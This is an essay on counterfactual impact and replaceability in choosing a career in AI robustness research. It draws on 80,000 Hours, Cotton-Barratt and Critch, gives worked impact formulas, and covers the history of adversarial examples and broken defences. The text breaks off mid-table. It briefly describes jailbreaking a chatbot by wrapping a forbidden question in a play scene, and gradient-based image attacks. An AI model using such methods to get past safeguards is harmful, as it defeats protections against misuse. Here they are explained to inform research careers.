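# Counterfactual impact and replaceability in choosing a career in AI robustness research

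## Counterfactual impact, replaceability and robustness: the basic ideas

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. People who choose a career partly to do good have argued about the idea since the early 2010s, especially in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of the movement, made counterfactual impact one of its founding ideas in 2012.

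Many people already work in AI robustness research, plenty of them for ordinary academic or commercial reasons, so one more person who cares about safety might add a great deal or almost nothing. How much they add depends partly on how crowded the field is and partly on how well somebody else would do the particular job on offer. People often treat these as the same thing, but even a crowded field can have a job that the next candidate would do badly.

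### What robustness researchers work on

Robustness research tries to make AI systems behave acceptably on inputs that are hostile or unlike their training data. Unfamiliar inputs can arise without any hostile intent. For example, a model trained on chest X-rays from one hospital's scanner may do worse on images from another hospital, whose machines produce a different contrast. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

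In other cases, someone causes the failure deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with a few stickers placed so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. One threat model might describe a stranger who can only type into a public chatbot, can try as often as she likes, and wants working instructions for a nerve agent. A defence that works against her may be useless against someone who has a copy of the model and can retrain it.

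The usual attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots, is a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might put a forbidden question inside a request for a scene from a play, and the model answers in character. A safeguard is a measure that stops a deployed model from giving dangerous help. Developers can train the model to refuse, or use a separate program that reads each answer and blocks any with, for example, steps for culturing a pathogen. Much of this work aims to prevent catastrophic misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

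A robustness researcher may therefore invent attacks, build filters, or measure how well either performs under a stated threat model. These jobs draw on different pools of applicants, which is one reason to doubt any single conclusion about the whole field.

### The surgeon, and Todd's retreat

Replaceability is how closely the next available candidate would match a person's work in a given role. 80,000 Hours explained it with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had not taken the post, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so her counterfactual impact is smaller than the 100 lives she saved directly.

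The philosopher William MacAskill gave the argument an academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. If the charity's next choice would save nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. MacAskill used this to argue for earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), because few people in such jobs give much away and a donor's gifts are therefore hard to replace. His "conservative" calculation had a donor paying for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one Sophie would have joined. It also assumed that half of the good she would have done there would happen without her, so donating would make forty times the difference (2 × 10 × 2). Nobody had measured that share, which is nine-tenths in the example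 of Sophie as a doctor, and MacAskill concedes in a footnote that real cases can be considerably more complex.

By July 2014 replaceability was "a core concept in discussions of career choice" among effective altruists, according to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* On 27 July 2015, Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's founders, withdrew much of its earlier emphasis on the idea in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. Todd kept the surgeon example and its logic, but argued that they show only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and that half of a large benefit is still large. He had seen people treat a smaller impact as no impact at all. Some defended jobs that others thought harmful, such as some in finance, because someone else would do the harm anyway, while others dismissed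 work at high-impact nonprofits because someone else would do the good.

He gave three reasons for thinking that the discount may be modest:

- If the first choice declines, the employer may find nobody else at that salary, and the job stays empty.
- The person with the offer is the top candidate, and may be much better than the next one. Organisations often say that they find it really hard to hire.
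- The candidate who would otherwise have had the job is free to do good somewhere else.

Todd also apologised that 80,000 Hours had, in its early days, sometimes presented a misleadingly simple picture in which direct impact was typically near zero, and that it had been slow to correct this picture after noticing the misuse. He worried that this had put some people off jobs in high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. In practice, he advised readers to focus on things they could judge more reliably: whether the organisation does high-impact work, whether they fit the position, and whether the job builds career capital (the skills, credentials and connections that raise a person's later impact). Anyone who still wanted to base a decision on replaceability could ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

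The claim about the top candidate is the easiest of the three to model. For 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, used a spreadsheet to generate random pools of imaginary applicants and recorded the gap between the best and the second best. When ability followed a normal distribution, roughly as height does, the gap shrank as the pool grew and settled at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the top candidate was a modest setback. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of exceptional people, the gap widened as the pool grew. A larger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain an outlier, and with Wiblin's settings the second effect was larger. A job can therefore attract hundreds of applicants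 and still have a top candidate who is much better than the runner-up.

The results depend heavily on those settings. With a thinner tail, the gap stayed constant however many people applied. Errors in judging candidates shrink every gap, and people who would be very bad at a job, or far too good for it, mostly do not apply. For an employer who hires ten people at once, the relevant difference is between the tenth and eleventh candidates, which in the log-normal case was a twentieth of the difference between the top two. Wiblin did not know which distribution fits real jobs. Some evidence pointed to a normal distribution even for doctors, but he suspected high variance at the top in academic research. For a robustness team that recruits steadily from the same pool, the comparison between the tenth and eleventh candidates is probably the better guide, and it makes each hire look more replaceable.

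### One role, in numbers

Todd's reasons act on different quantities, and it helps to write these down. Call the person deciding the applicant, and the next candidate the runner-up. Let V be the value of the applicant's work in the role, V′ the value of the runner-up's work in the same role, and q the chance that the employer fills the role if the applicant declines. Let D be the displacement effect, the value that the runner-up produces elsewhere if she does not get the job. Let A be the value of the applicant's own best alternative. Then

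**net impact = V + qD − qV′ − A**

The formula comes from comparing two outcomes. If the applicant accepts, the world gets V, plus D from the runner-up's work elsewhere. If the applicant declines, the world gets A, and with probability q the runner-up takes the job, which adds V′ but loses D. With probability 1 − q the employer hires nobody and the runner-up still produces D elsewhere, so D cancels out. D therefore affects the comparison only if the runner-up takes the job, which is why q multiplies both D and V′.

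This example compares two invented roles, with impact measured in arbitrary units. One is easy to fill well, such as a research post at a famous AI company. The other is hard to fill, such as a badly paid post in a small public testing team.

| Role | V | V′ | q | D | A | Net impact | Net impact if D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-filled | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 34 | −2 |
| Hard-to-fill | 60 | 40 | 0.3 | 20 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

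For the well-filled role the sum is 100 + 36 − 72 − 30 = 34, and for the hard-to-fill role it is 60 + 6 − 12 − 30 = 24, so the role at the famous company is better. If D is zero, as is implicit in the simple surgeon argument, the order reverses. The well-filled role then comes out at −2, slightly worse than the applicant's alternative, and the hard-to-fill role at 18. If D is the same in both roles, the ranking flips when D is about 33. The choice can therefore depend on what the runner-up for a job went on to do, which the applicant will hardly ever observe.

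Rearranging the formula gives V − A − q(V′ − D). If the runner-up does as much good elsewhere as she would have done in the role, the bracket is zero and replaceability does not affect the decision, however many other people applied. Todd made this point informally to his colleague Arden Koehler in a podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). He argued that either nobody else would have taken the job, and the person has their full impact, or somebody would have, and that somebody is now free to do something else. Koehler objected that if the world holds only a hundred openings for great work and the applicant takes the hundredth, the runner-up has nowhere comparable to go. Todd agreed that this makes people more replaceable, but said the runner-up can always do some good by earning money and giving part of it away. He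 also thought at the time that effective altruism was short of the managers and organisations it needed to absorb people, a shortage that makes D small.

Todd expressed the whole correction as a "replaceability factor", which is counterfactual impact divided by visible impact. Koehler noticed that the name is backwards, since a more replaceable person has a lower factor. A doctor who seems to save 100 lives but really adds 10 has a factor of 10%. In the invented roles, before subtracting A, the factors are 64% and 90%, and with D at zero they are 28% and 80%.

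Part of the correction comes from the labour market. When one more person is willing to do a job, pay falls a little and employers hire slightly more people, so the newcomer adds some fraction of a job. Todd guessed that this correction averages about 0.5. A reader commenting on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* put the addition at between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, which is too much to treat a direct contribution as negligible. These are guesses from textbook economics, and extreme cases are more informative. If a profession fixes its numbers, as Todd believed English barristers do, a newcomer only changes who holds the place. In a field growing faster than its managers can recruit, employers take anyone above a certain bar, and each good applicant adds to the workforce for years. In 2020 Todd described AI safety research in roughly those terms, saying that a person with sufficient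 skill could usually get a job.

### When the other applicants want different things

The formula puts V, V′ and D on one scale, as if the applicant and the runner-up agreed about what is worth doing. The EA Forum essay *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* works through that case. A software developer joins Charity A. The runner-up, who is nearly as good, goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone weaker. That weaker developer goes to Charity C and improves things there too. D has to include the effects of this whole chain. The chain may also end with someone taking a job that would otherwise have stayed vacant. In the essay's example, a machine learning expert who is willing to work for government or a small charity will probably find a job that could have gone unfilled, and even if several people applied, one of the rejected applicants can fill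 a gap elsewhere.

Suppose that the applicant wants to prevent catastrophic misuse, while the runner-up enjoys the mathematics of image classifiers. D is then lower by the applicant's values, because the runner-up would prove theorems elsewhere, and each further person in the chain is likely to be closer to the average of the profession and further from the applicant's concerns. But V′ may also be lower, because the runner-up would have followed her own interests in the role. In the podcast with Koehler, Todd reported a general sense that people who care about making AI safe pick much more effective research topics than people with a purely intellectual interest.

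Only the difference between V′ and D enters the sum, so the amount of freedom in the job determines which effect is larger. In the well-filled role, cutting D from 40 to 10 lowers net impact from 34 to 7 if the job is to run a fixed set of tests, because the runner-up would do it much as before and V′ stays at 80. If the holder sets the research agenda, V′ might also drop, to 50, which would bring net impact back to 34. An applicant with unusual priorities therefore has more reason to look for freedom in the job than for a prestigious employer. The same reasoning favours roles that nobody else would fill, because most of their value comes from the applicant's own work and little depends on someone else's preferences.

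When people share a goal, they can divide the work by comparative advantage, which means being better suited to one task than to others, relative to the other people who could share the work. Imagine that in a year Ana could produce four studies of attacks or eight policy briefs, and Ben two studies or one brief. Ana is better at both, but a study takes her as long as two briefs, while it takes Ben only as long as half a brief. The pair therefore gets the most done if Ben works mostly on studies and Ana mostly on briefs. Giving the studies to whoever is best at them would have assigned them to Ana, and the pair would have produced less. Similarly, a strong robustness researcher may do more good elsewhere if colleagues who are much better at robustness work than at anything else can cover it.

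### Crowded fields and the 1/N rule

All of this needs facts about a role. A student choosing a subject has no offer in hand and no runner-up to think about, so advisers use a coarser tool, usually under the name importance, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the first version to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and calls the three parts scale, neglectedness and solvability. They multiply together:

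**good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person)**

Importance is how much better the world would be with the problem solved. To judge tractability, assessors in practice ask what fraction of the problem would be solved by doubling the effort. Neglectedness depends on how many people already work on the problem. If there are N, one more is an increase of 1/N. If importance and tractability are held constant, the value of an extra person is therefore proportional to 1/N, so a newcomer to a field of 1,000 adds a tenth of what they would add to a field of 100. The scoring table published by 80,000 Hours reflects this. A problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, one with 1,000 scores 6 and one with 10,000 scores 4, with two points representing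 a factor of ten.

Holding tractability steady is a substantial assumption, because it means every doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress, whether from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. If N people work on the problem, the total benefit is B = k ln N for some constant k, and one more person adds k ln((N + 1)/N), or about k/N. With k = 100, the eleventh person adds about 9.5 units, the hundred-and-first about 1, and the thousand-and-first about 0.1.

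Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, called this pattern a law of logarithmic returns. *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents it as a good first approximation for any area with many disparate problems. A companion essay by Cotton-Barratt derives it by assuming that the difficulty of the problems ranges smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that difficulty and benefit are not strongly connected, and that no single discovery is far more important than the rest. There are then about as many problems of difficulty 10 to 100 as of difficulty 100 to 1,000, and solving either batch does about as much good, but the harder batch takes ten times as much work. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each equal step of progress therefore takes about ten times as much work as the one before.

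The logarithmic rule still roughly holds under some different assumptions. Cotton-Barratt simulated researchers who know nothing and work on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. Under the rule, an extra unit of work after 1,000 units should return a fifth as much as one after 200; in the simulation, it returned about a quarter as much. The rule also loosely fits data on US drug approvals, which have continued at a roughly constant rate while research spending grew exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt notes that other causes may contribute. He expects returns to be higher than the rule predicts at the very start of a field's life and lower near the end.

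An assessor of robustness must first decide whom to count. N is much larger if it includes everyone who publishes on adversarial examples than if it includes only those who test defences against catastrophic misuse, and the judgements of 2020 to 2022 that robustness was already crowded depend on that choice. The 80,000 Hours framework page acknowledges that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones. Its neglectedness score covers only direct effort by people consciously working on the problem, while the tractability score reflects what others contribute by accident. The page adds that neglect is a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. *Against neglectedness*, another EA Forum essay, argues more broadly that the approach emphasises neglectedness at the expense of individual traits and does not account for how steeply returns diminish in a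 given field. That seems a fair criticism of using 1/N alone to choose a job.

The 1/N rule gives the value of enlarging a field by one person, but taking a job may not enlarge the field. A tiny, neglected field might have one funded post and eighty good applicants, in which case q is close to 1 and the person hired mostly does work that another applicant would have done. A field of five thousand might still have posts in one speciality that stay vacant for a year. Anyone who uses both tools should avoid discounting twice, because V in the role formula should already be the value of work at the margin. In Todd's version of the medical example, that is the contribution of the 100,001st doctor, when the first 100,000 are already treating the neediest patients.

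### Results that only arrive sooner

Research has a further complication. If one researcher misses a theorem or a defence, another can still find it later, whereas a patient who goes without an operation may die. Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the right measure only if work left undone today could never be done later, and that somebody probably will do it later. On this view, a researcher's contribution is how much sooner a result arrives. If a new defence prevents harm worth b a year, and a rival group would have found it two years later, the discoverer's counterfactual impact is 2b, however much harm the defence prevents over its lifetime.

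If returns to research effort are logarithmic, we can roughly estimate how much an average researcher speeds up a field. Suppose a hypothetical field has accumulated 1,000 worker-years of effort and is adding 200 a year. One extra worker-year moves it ahead by 1/200 of a year, or a little under two days. Once the field has accumulated 2,000 worker-years and is adding 400 a year, an extra worker-year moves it ahead by less than a day, because it is a smaller share of the field's total effort. These figures assume that the new researcher is average and doesn't influence what anyone else works on. Someone who starts a line of work that others had no plans to start may bring it forward by years.

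The shrinking lead is one reason to prefer early work. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people who want to reduce existential risk should favour earlier work and risks that might arrive early, because it is uncertain when risks will arrive, returns diminish, and more people will probably join later. In robustness research, a two-year head start on a defence gives two years of protection if attackers are already targeting the systems it covers, but none if those systems come into use only after the rival group would have published.

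## 2013 to 2019: image classifiers and the first advice to enter robustness research

The attackers in the early robustness papers were mostly hypothetical. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a neural network labelled correctly, changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and got completely different labels. The network confidently labelled altered pictures of a school bus and a white dog as ostriches, as Toner and Acharya recount in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

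Szegedy and one of his co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, followed this with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), written with Jonathon Shlens, which gave a quick way to make such images. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would make the answer worse. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

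**altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))**

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. Each change is tiny, but an image has thousands of pixels and all the changes push the network towards error.

### The standard threat model and adversarial training

Most of the defence papers that followed used the same threat model. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may add a perturbation δ no larger than a fixed limit ε, and wins if the classifier then gives a wrong label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues inferred these rules from well over fifty papers, many of which did not state them clearly.

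Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm, commonly the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.031 lets each value change by about 8 steps out of 256. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's weights, while in a black-box attack she can only submit images and see the network's answers.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

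**min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

In the formula, S is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. For each image, the inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation δ that gives the highest loss. E averages this worst-case loss over all the images, and the outer minimisation chooses the weights that minimise this average. Ordinary training is the same problem without δ.

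Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on a clean image and 5 on the worst allowed version of it, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first network because its clean loss is lower, and adversarial training favours the second because its worst-case loss is lower.

Solving the inner problem exactly is intractable in general, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. Their attack starts from a random point within the limit, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back inside the limit if the step went too far, and repeats. Training then adjusts the weights so the network labels the attacked image correctly. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images, it kept ending at similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients would do much better, though they left that as a conjecture.

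Mądry and colleagues' best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, labelled more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the figure was 46%, whereas an ordinary network gets about 95% of unaltered images right. They nevertheless concluded that secure neural networks were within reach, and they published their networks as a challenge for others to attack.

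### Defences published and broken

Adversarial training survived outside scrutiny better than most of its rivals. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers had claimed that they resisted white-box attackers. They left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The network looks robust because attacks that follow the gradient fail.

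One such defence cleans each image before passing it to the classifier, using an operation that has no usable gradient. The cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, so Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally when computing the network's answer, but treated it as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough to find an adversarial example over many steps. Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

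"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partly defeated the other, under the threat model each defence's paper had set. Tested without added adversarial training, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with their claim, and a related method kept 15% under a tighter limit on the attacker.

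Some of the warning signs were simple. An attacker allowed to change an image without limit can replace it, so if such an attack fails, the test is faulty. An attacker who can see the weights should also do at least as well as one who cannot, but Gilmer and colleagues noticed that several papers reported such attackers doing worse.

By 2019, three papers had reported that a combined 18 defences were weaker than first claimed. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner wrote all three, with Anish Athalye as a co-author on one. That year Carlini, Athalye and many of the field's best-known researchers, including Goodfellow and Mądry, published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a paper on how to test defences properly. They wrote that most papers proposing defences soon turn out to be incorrect. Researchers were still breaking new defences years later. In a 2024 paper listed in the online bibliography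 *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, Carlini broke a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of code.

This record matters for counterfactual impact because the 1/N rule rests on the assumption that a field's existing workers have already made the easy progress. If most published defences do not work, much of a field's basic work can remain undone despite many papers. A few people who were good at testing defences also seem to have contributed far more than the average author, and this long-tailed pattern makes a top candidate hard to replace. That inference needs some caution, because the tally of broken defences partly reflects how much easier attacking is. An attacker has to find only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Other researchers might also have found the same flaws a year or two later.

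### The missing attacker

Gilmer and colleagues, whose group at Google Brain and Princeton included Goodfellow, had a different complaint. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found no compelling example. In the cases they could think of, attackers had much more freedom:

- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter. The viewers are on his side and will put up with cropping or a recording of a television screen.
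- A spammer composes an image from scratch to get an advertisement through, and has no original image to stay close to.
- A malware author can rewrite the program in any way that leaves it working.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show the face-recognition camera anything at all.

The most popular example in the defence papers was a stop sign altered to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars already have to deal with signs that have blown over, so making a classifier resist invisible changes might be a poor trade-off if it then reads ordinary signs less well.

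They also objected that a norm is a bad measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it counts as a large perturbation. A limit on the norm therefore excludes many subtle attacks, even though the standard threat model was supposed to describe subtle attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues exempted older work on spam and malware, which had realistic attackers, from their criticism, along with papers that studied perturbations for reasons other than security. They called their own scenarios sketches and accepted that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer, even if the attacker does not strictly need it to be subtle.

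Mądry and colleagues had described robustness to well-defined classes of attack as a stepping stone towards fully resistant models. This view has some merit, because an attacker who can change anything can also make small changes, which a fully resistant classifier must withstand. The disagreement is about whether methods for small perturbations lead to methods for large ones. If they do not, the field could keep improving its scores without making any deployed system safer. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that used the standard rules to secure a real system.

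This changes V, the value of the work itself, independently of replaceability. A researcher might be the only person able to prove a certain result about ℓ∞ perturbations and still prevent very little harm. Someone who switched to a realistic threat model would have had fewer competitors in machine learning but more in computer security, where people had worked on spam filters for years.

### How robustness became a safety career

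Robustness entered the AI safety agenda by a separate route. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed five research problems, one of which was robustness to distribution shift. The paper focused mainly on accidents. Toner and Acharya describe it as a paper by AI researchers for AI researchers, intended to turn philosophical worries about advanced AI into technical problems that people could work on. By September 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind had made robustness, including robustness to adversarial inputs, one of three main areas of safety research, alongside specification and assurance. People who had been studying adversarial examples for different reasons could now describe their work as AI safety.

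Two months later, 80,000 Hours published *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), the first detailed advice on how to get into this work. Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at Google Brain, wrote it with the organisation's staff for software engineers who wanted to join safety teams. The guide named reward learning, robustness and interpretability as areas whose questions would all need answers if AI development was to go well. This is a very general claim about direct impact, and Olsson did not rank the areas.

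To get hired, she wrote, readers who had learned the basics of machine learning should choose a subfield relevant to an employer they liked, read a few dozen of its main papers and rebuild some of its basic algorithms. She expected this to take at least 200 hours. She listed four possible subfields: defences against adversarial examples, verification of neural networks (proving that a network behaves correctly within stated limits), deep reinforcement learning and interpretability. Readers did not need to produce new research, or even to focus on safety, at this stage.

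The guide therefore recommended robustness mainly as an entry route and a way to build career capital. Its case study does not involve robustness. Daniel Ziegler, a software engineer, asked Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Following his advice, Ziegler spent about six weeks on deep reinforcement learning, a method in which systems learn by trial and error, and got a job on the team. On the page for a podcast with Olsson and Ziegler, 80,000 Hours contrasted those six weeks with the six years his PhD might have taken.

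The guide did list employers for robustness work. DeepMind was hiring research engineers for its Safe and Robust AI team. Google AI had no dedicated safety team but did research on robustness and security. Readers who couldn't get a safety role could take a related job and move into safety later.

Olsson and 80,000 Hours said that research engineering jobs outside safety were likely to be more competitive than jobs on safety teams, and that some safety teams wanted a growing number of engineers. If so, an engineer who joined one of those teams was probably less replaceable than one who took an ordinary research job at the same company. They did not estimate how many people already worked on adversarial examples or ask who would take a job if the reader turned it down. 80,000 Hours added a note in February 2022 saying that the need for engineers seemed even greater.

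The omission seems reasonable for the guide's purpose. Someone who rebuilds a known defence to prepare for an interview gains the same skill however many people have worked on the problem, and whether or not the defence would stop a real attacker. Both factors matter much more to someone who plans to spend years inventing new defences, and the guide offered them little help.

### How many papers

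Carlini kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples, which he described as unfiltered. The list had more than 1,000 papers according to his reading list for newcomers (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019. It had 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced that a research group in Japan was continuing it. The group picks out new preprints with a classifier it trained on Carlini's entries. Waseda University lists 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, including 226 from August 2026.

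These figures were compiled by two different methods, so they are not strictly comparable. Carlini's list grew by roughly 180 papers a month between November 2019 and September 2025, and the continuation by about 240 a month, but the change of method may explain some of that difference. The continuation includes any paper that the classifier rates at least 40% likely to belong, and one of the August entries is about web firewalls. The subject has also broadened. The August papers include camouflage clothing that hides people from cameras, a method for making traffic-sign recognition more robust, and defences against jailbreaks of language models.

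Toner and Acharya instead grouped papers by how they cite one another. They found three groups with a large share of robustness research. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples, and the others had 967 and 781. The total of 6,154 exceeded their counts for interpretability (5,004) and reward learning (4,039). The robustness groups had almost no papers from before 2014, and the number rose sharply around 2017.

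CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts AI safety research as a whole, under a definition broad enough to include algorithmic fairness, and gives no separate count for robustness. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Annual output rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but safety remained about 2% of AI research. In the latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, ETO attributes 11,829 articles, or 21%, to authors at American organisations, which implies a total of about 56,000.

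| Source | What it counts | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Adversarial examples | Up to November 2019 | Over 1,000 |
| Carlini | Adversarial examples | Up to September 2025 | 13,697 |
| Waseda University | Similar papers, chosen by a classifier | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,806 |
| Toner and Acharya | Three groups of mainly robustness papers | Up to about 2021 | 6,154 |
| ETO | AI safety, broadly defined | 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 |
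| ETO | AI safety, broadly defined | 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 (implied) |

If papers were a fair measure of effort, then under the 1/N rule one more paper on adversarial examples in September 2025 would be worth about a fourteenth as much as one in November 2019. But if the problem is securing a real system against a realistic attacker, most of the papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised hardly belong in the count, and perhaps the defences that failed within months don't either.

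The counts also cover some kinds of robustness better than others. Toner and Acharya did not search for "distributional shift", because researchers use the phrase in so many parts of machine learning, so their figures mostly describe work on deliberate attacks. They suggested that the perceived prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. In that case, a large total for robustness could be a reason to enter one of its less-studied areas. ETO leaves out unpublished research, so it misses companies' internal work on protecting their own products.

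A paper count is most useful for judging how replaceable an ordinary paper is. More than seven new papers appeared each day in August 2026, so someone else would probably have soon published another modest improvement to a standard image attack. The count is a poor guide to how replaceable a person is in a particular job, because it doesn't measure how many people could do the work or how many applied.

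## 2020 to 2022: the argument that robustness was already crowded

By 2020, some safety researchers were judging whole fields directly instead of counting papers. Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) for students and established researchers who were thinking of changing field to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning risks at least as bad as human extinction. He scored ten areas of AI research, put robustness to distribution shift joint last for usefulness, and expected it to be hardly neglected by 2030.

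### Critch's scores

Three of the ten rows illustrate his reasoning: out-of-distribution robustness, which is his name for work on distribution shift; preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want; and interpretability, which makes a system's reasoning understandable to people.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
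| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

Helpfulness is how much new work in the area would reduce existential risk, after accounting for harmful uses of the results. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential risk would learn from the area. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and wrote that he made them with essentially no deference to other researchers.

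Critch's "neglect" score measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thought was needed, and he said explicitly that it does not measure "buzz". Neglectedness in the 1/N rule depends instead on how many people work on a problem. The difference affects how to read his scores for human-robot interaction, which were 5, 4 and 3 for the three years. He scored it this way because he wanted nearly all AI researchers to move towards it, but said he would take a point off each score for a reader who cared about the size of the field.

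Critch's scores for interpretability suggest that crowding was not his main reason for rating robustness so low. He expected companies to move into interpretability too, because developers who understand their own systems can build products faster, and he forecast that the two areas' neglect scores would be only one point apart by 2030. Their helpfulness scores differ much more. Critch thought interpretability would make developers less likely to misjudge what they had built and easier to hold to account, and that it might help rival countries agree treaties on the use of AI. In 2020 he called it a safe and valuable career move, although he might lose enthusiasm if the work became mostly commercial or military.

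### Two claims about companies

Critch's low scores for robustness rest largely on two claims about what companies do. The first is that they will fund robustness research themselves, since a company cannot sell a delivery robot that works only in the car park where its engineers trained it. Critch wrote that robustness to changing environments had never been especially neglected in the history of automation, because short-sighted commercial incentives push so strongly for it. He made a partial exception for reinforcement learning, where robustness had been somewhat neglected, though less so in 2020 than in 2015. If he is right, a safety-minded researcher who stays out of the field makes little difference, because a company's employees will find the same method, perhaps a little later.

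The other claim is that more reliability brings deployment forward without making the deployed system safer. If a company releases a system as soon as it is reliable enough, a better robustness method only gets the company to that point sooner. Critch similarly complained that faster progress on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, leaves society less time to agree on treaties. The claim about deployment concerns V, the value of the work itself, so it would apply even to a researcher nobody could replace.

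Critch also thought that robustness researchers seldom reflect much on society and human values, and so as a group failed to see the consequences of the technology they were helping to build. The paper he considered most valuable in this area, by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, was partly about making human organisations robust. It had eight citations when Critch wrote.

Critch's two claims about companies both assume that unreliability keeps products off the market, so companies would pay to fix it and fixing it would hasten release. Both claims are weak for failures that customers do not notice, because companies have less reason to work on those failures and a researcher who fixes them does little to speed up deployment.

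### Earlier release or safer release

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, questioned the deployment claim in the comments on Critch's post. He suggested that companies weigh several qualities at once. If a company releases a system when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches some level, better robustness research makes the system more reliable but slower at release.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system starts with 60 points for reliability and 60 for speed, and each score rises by 5 points a year. With extra robustness research, reliability rises by 10 points a year instead. In Critch's model, the company releases the system when reliability reaches 75, while in Christiano's it waits until the two scores add up to 150.

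| Release rule | Robustness research | Years to release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
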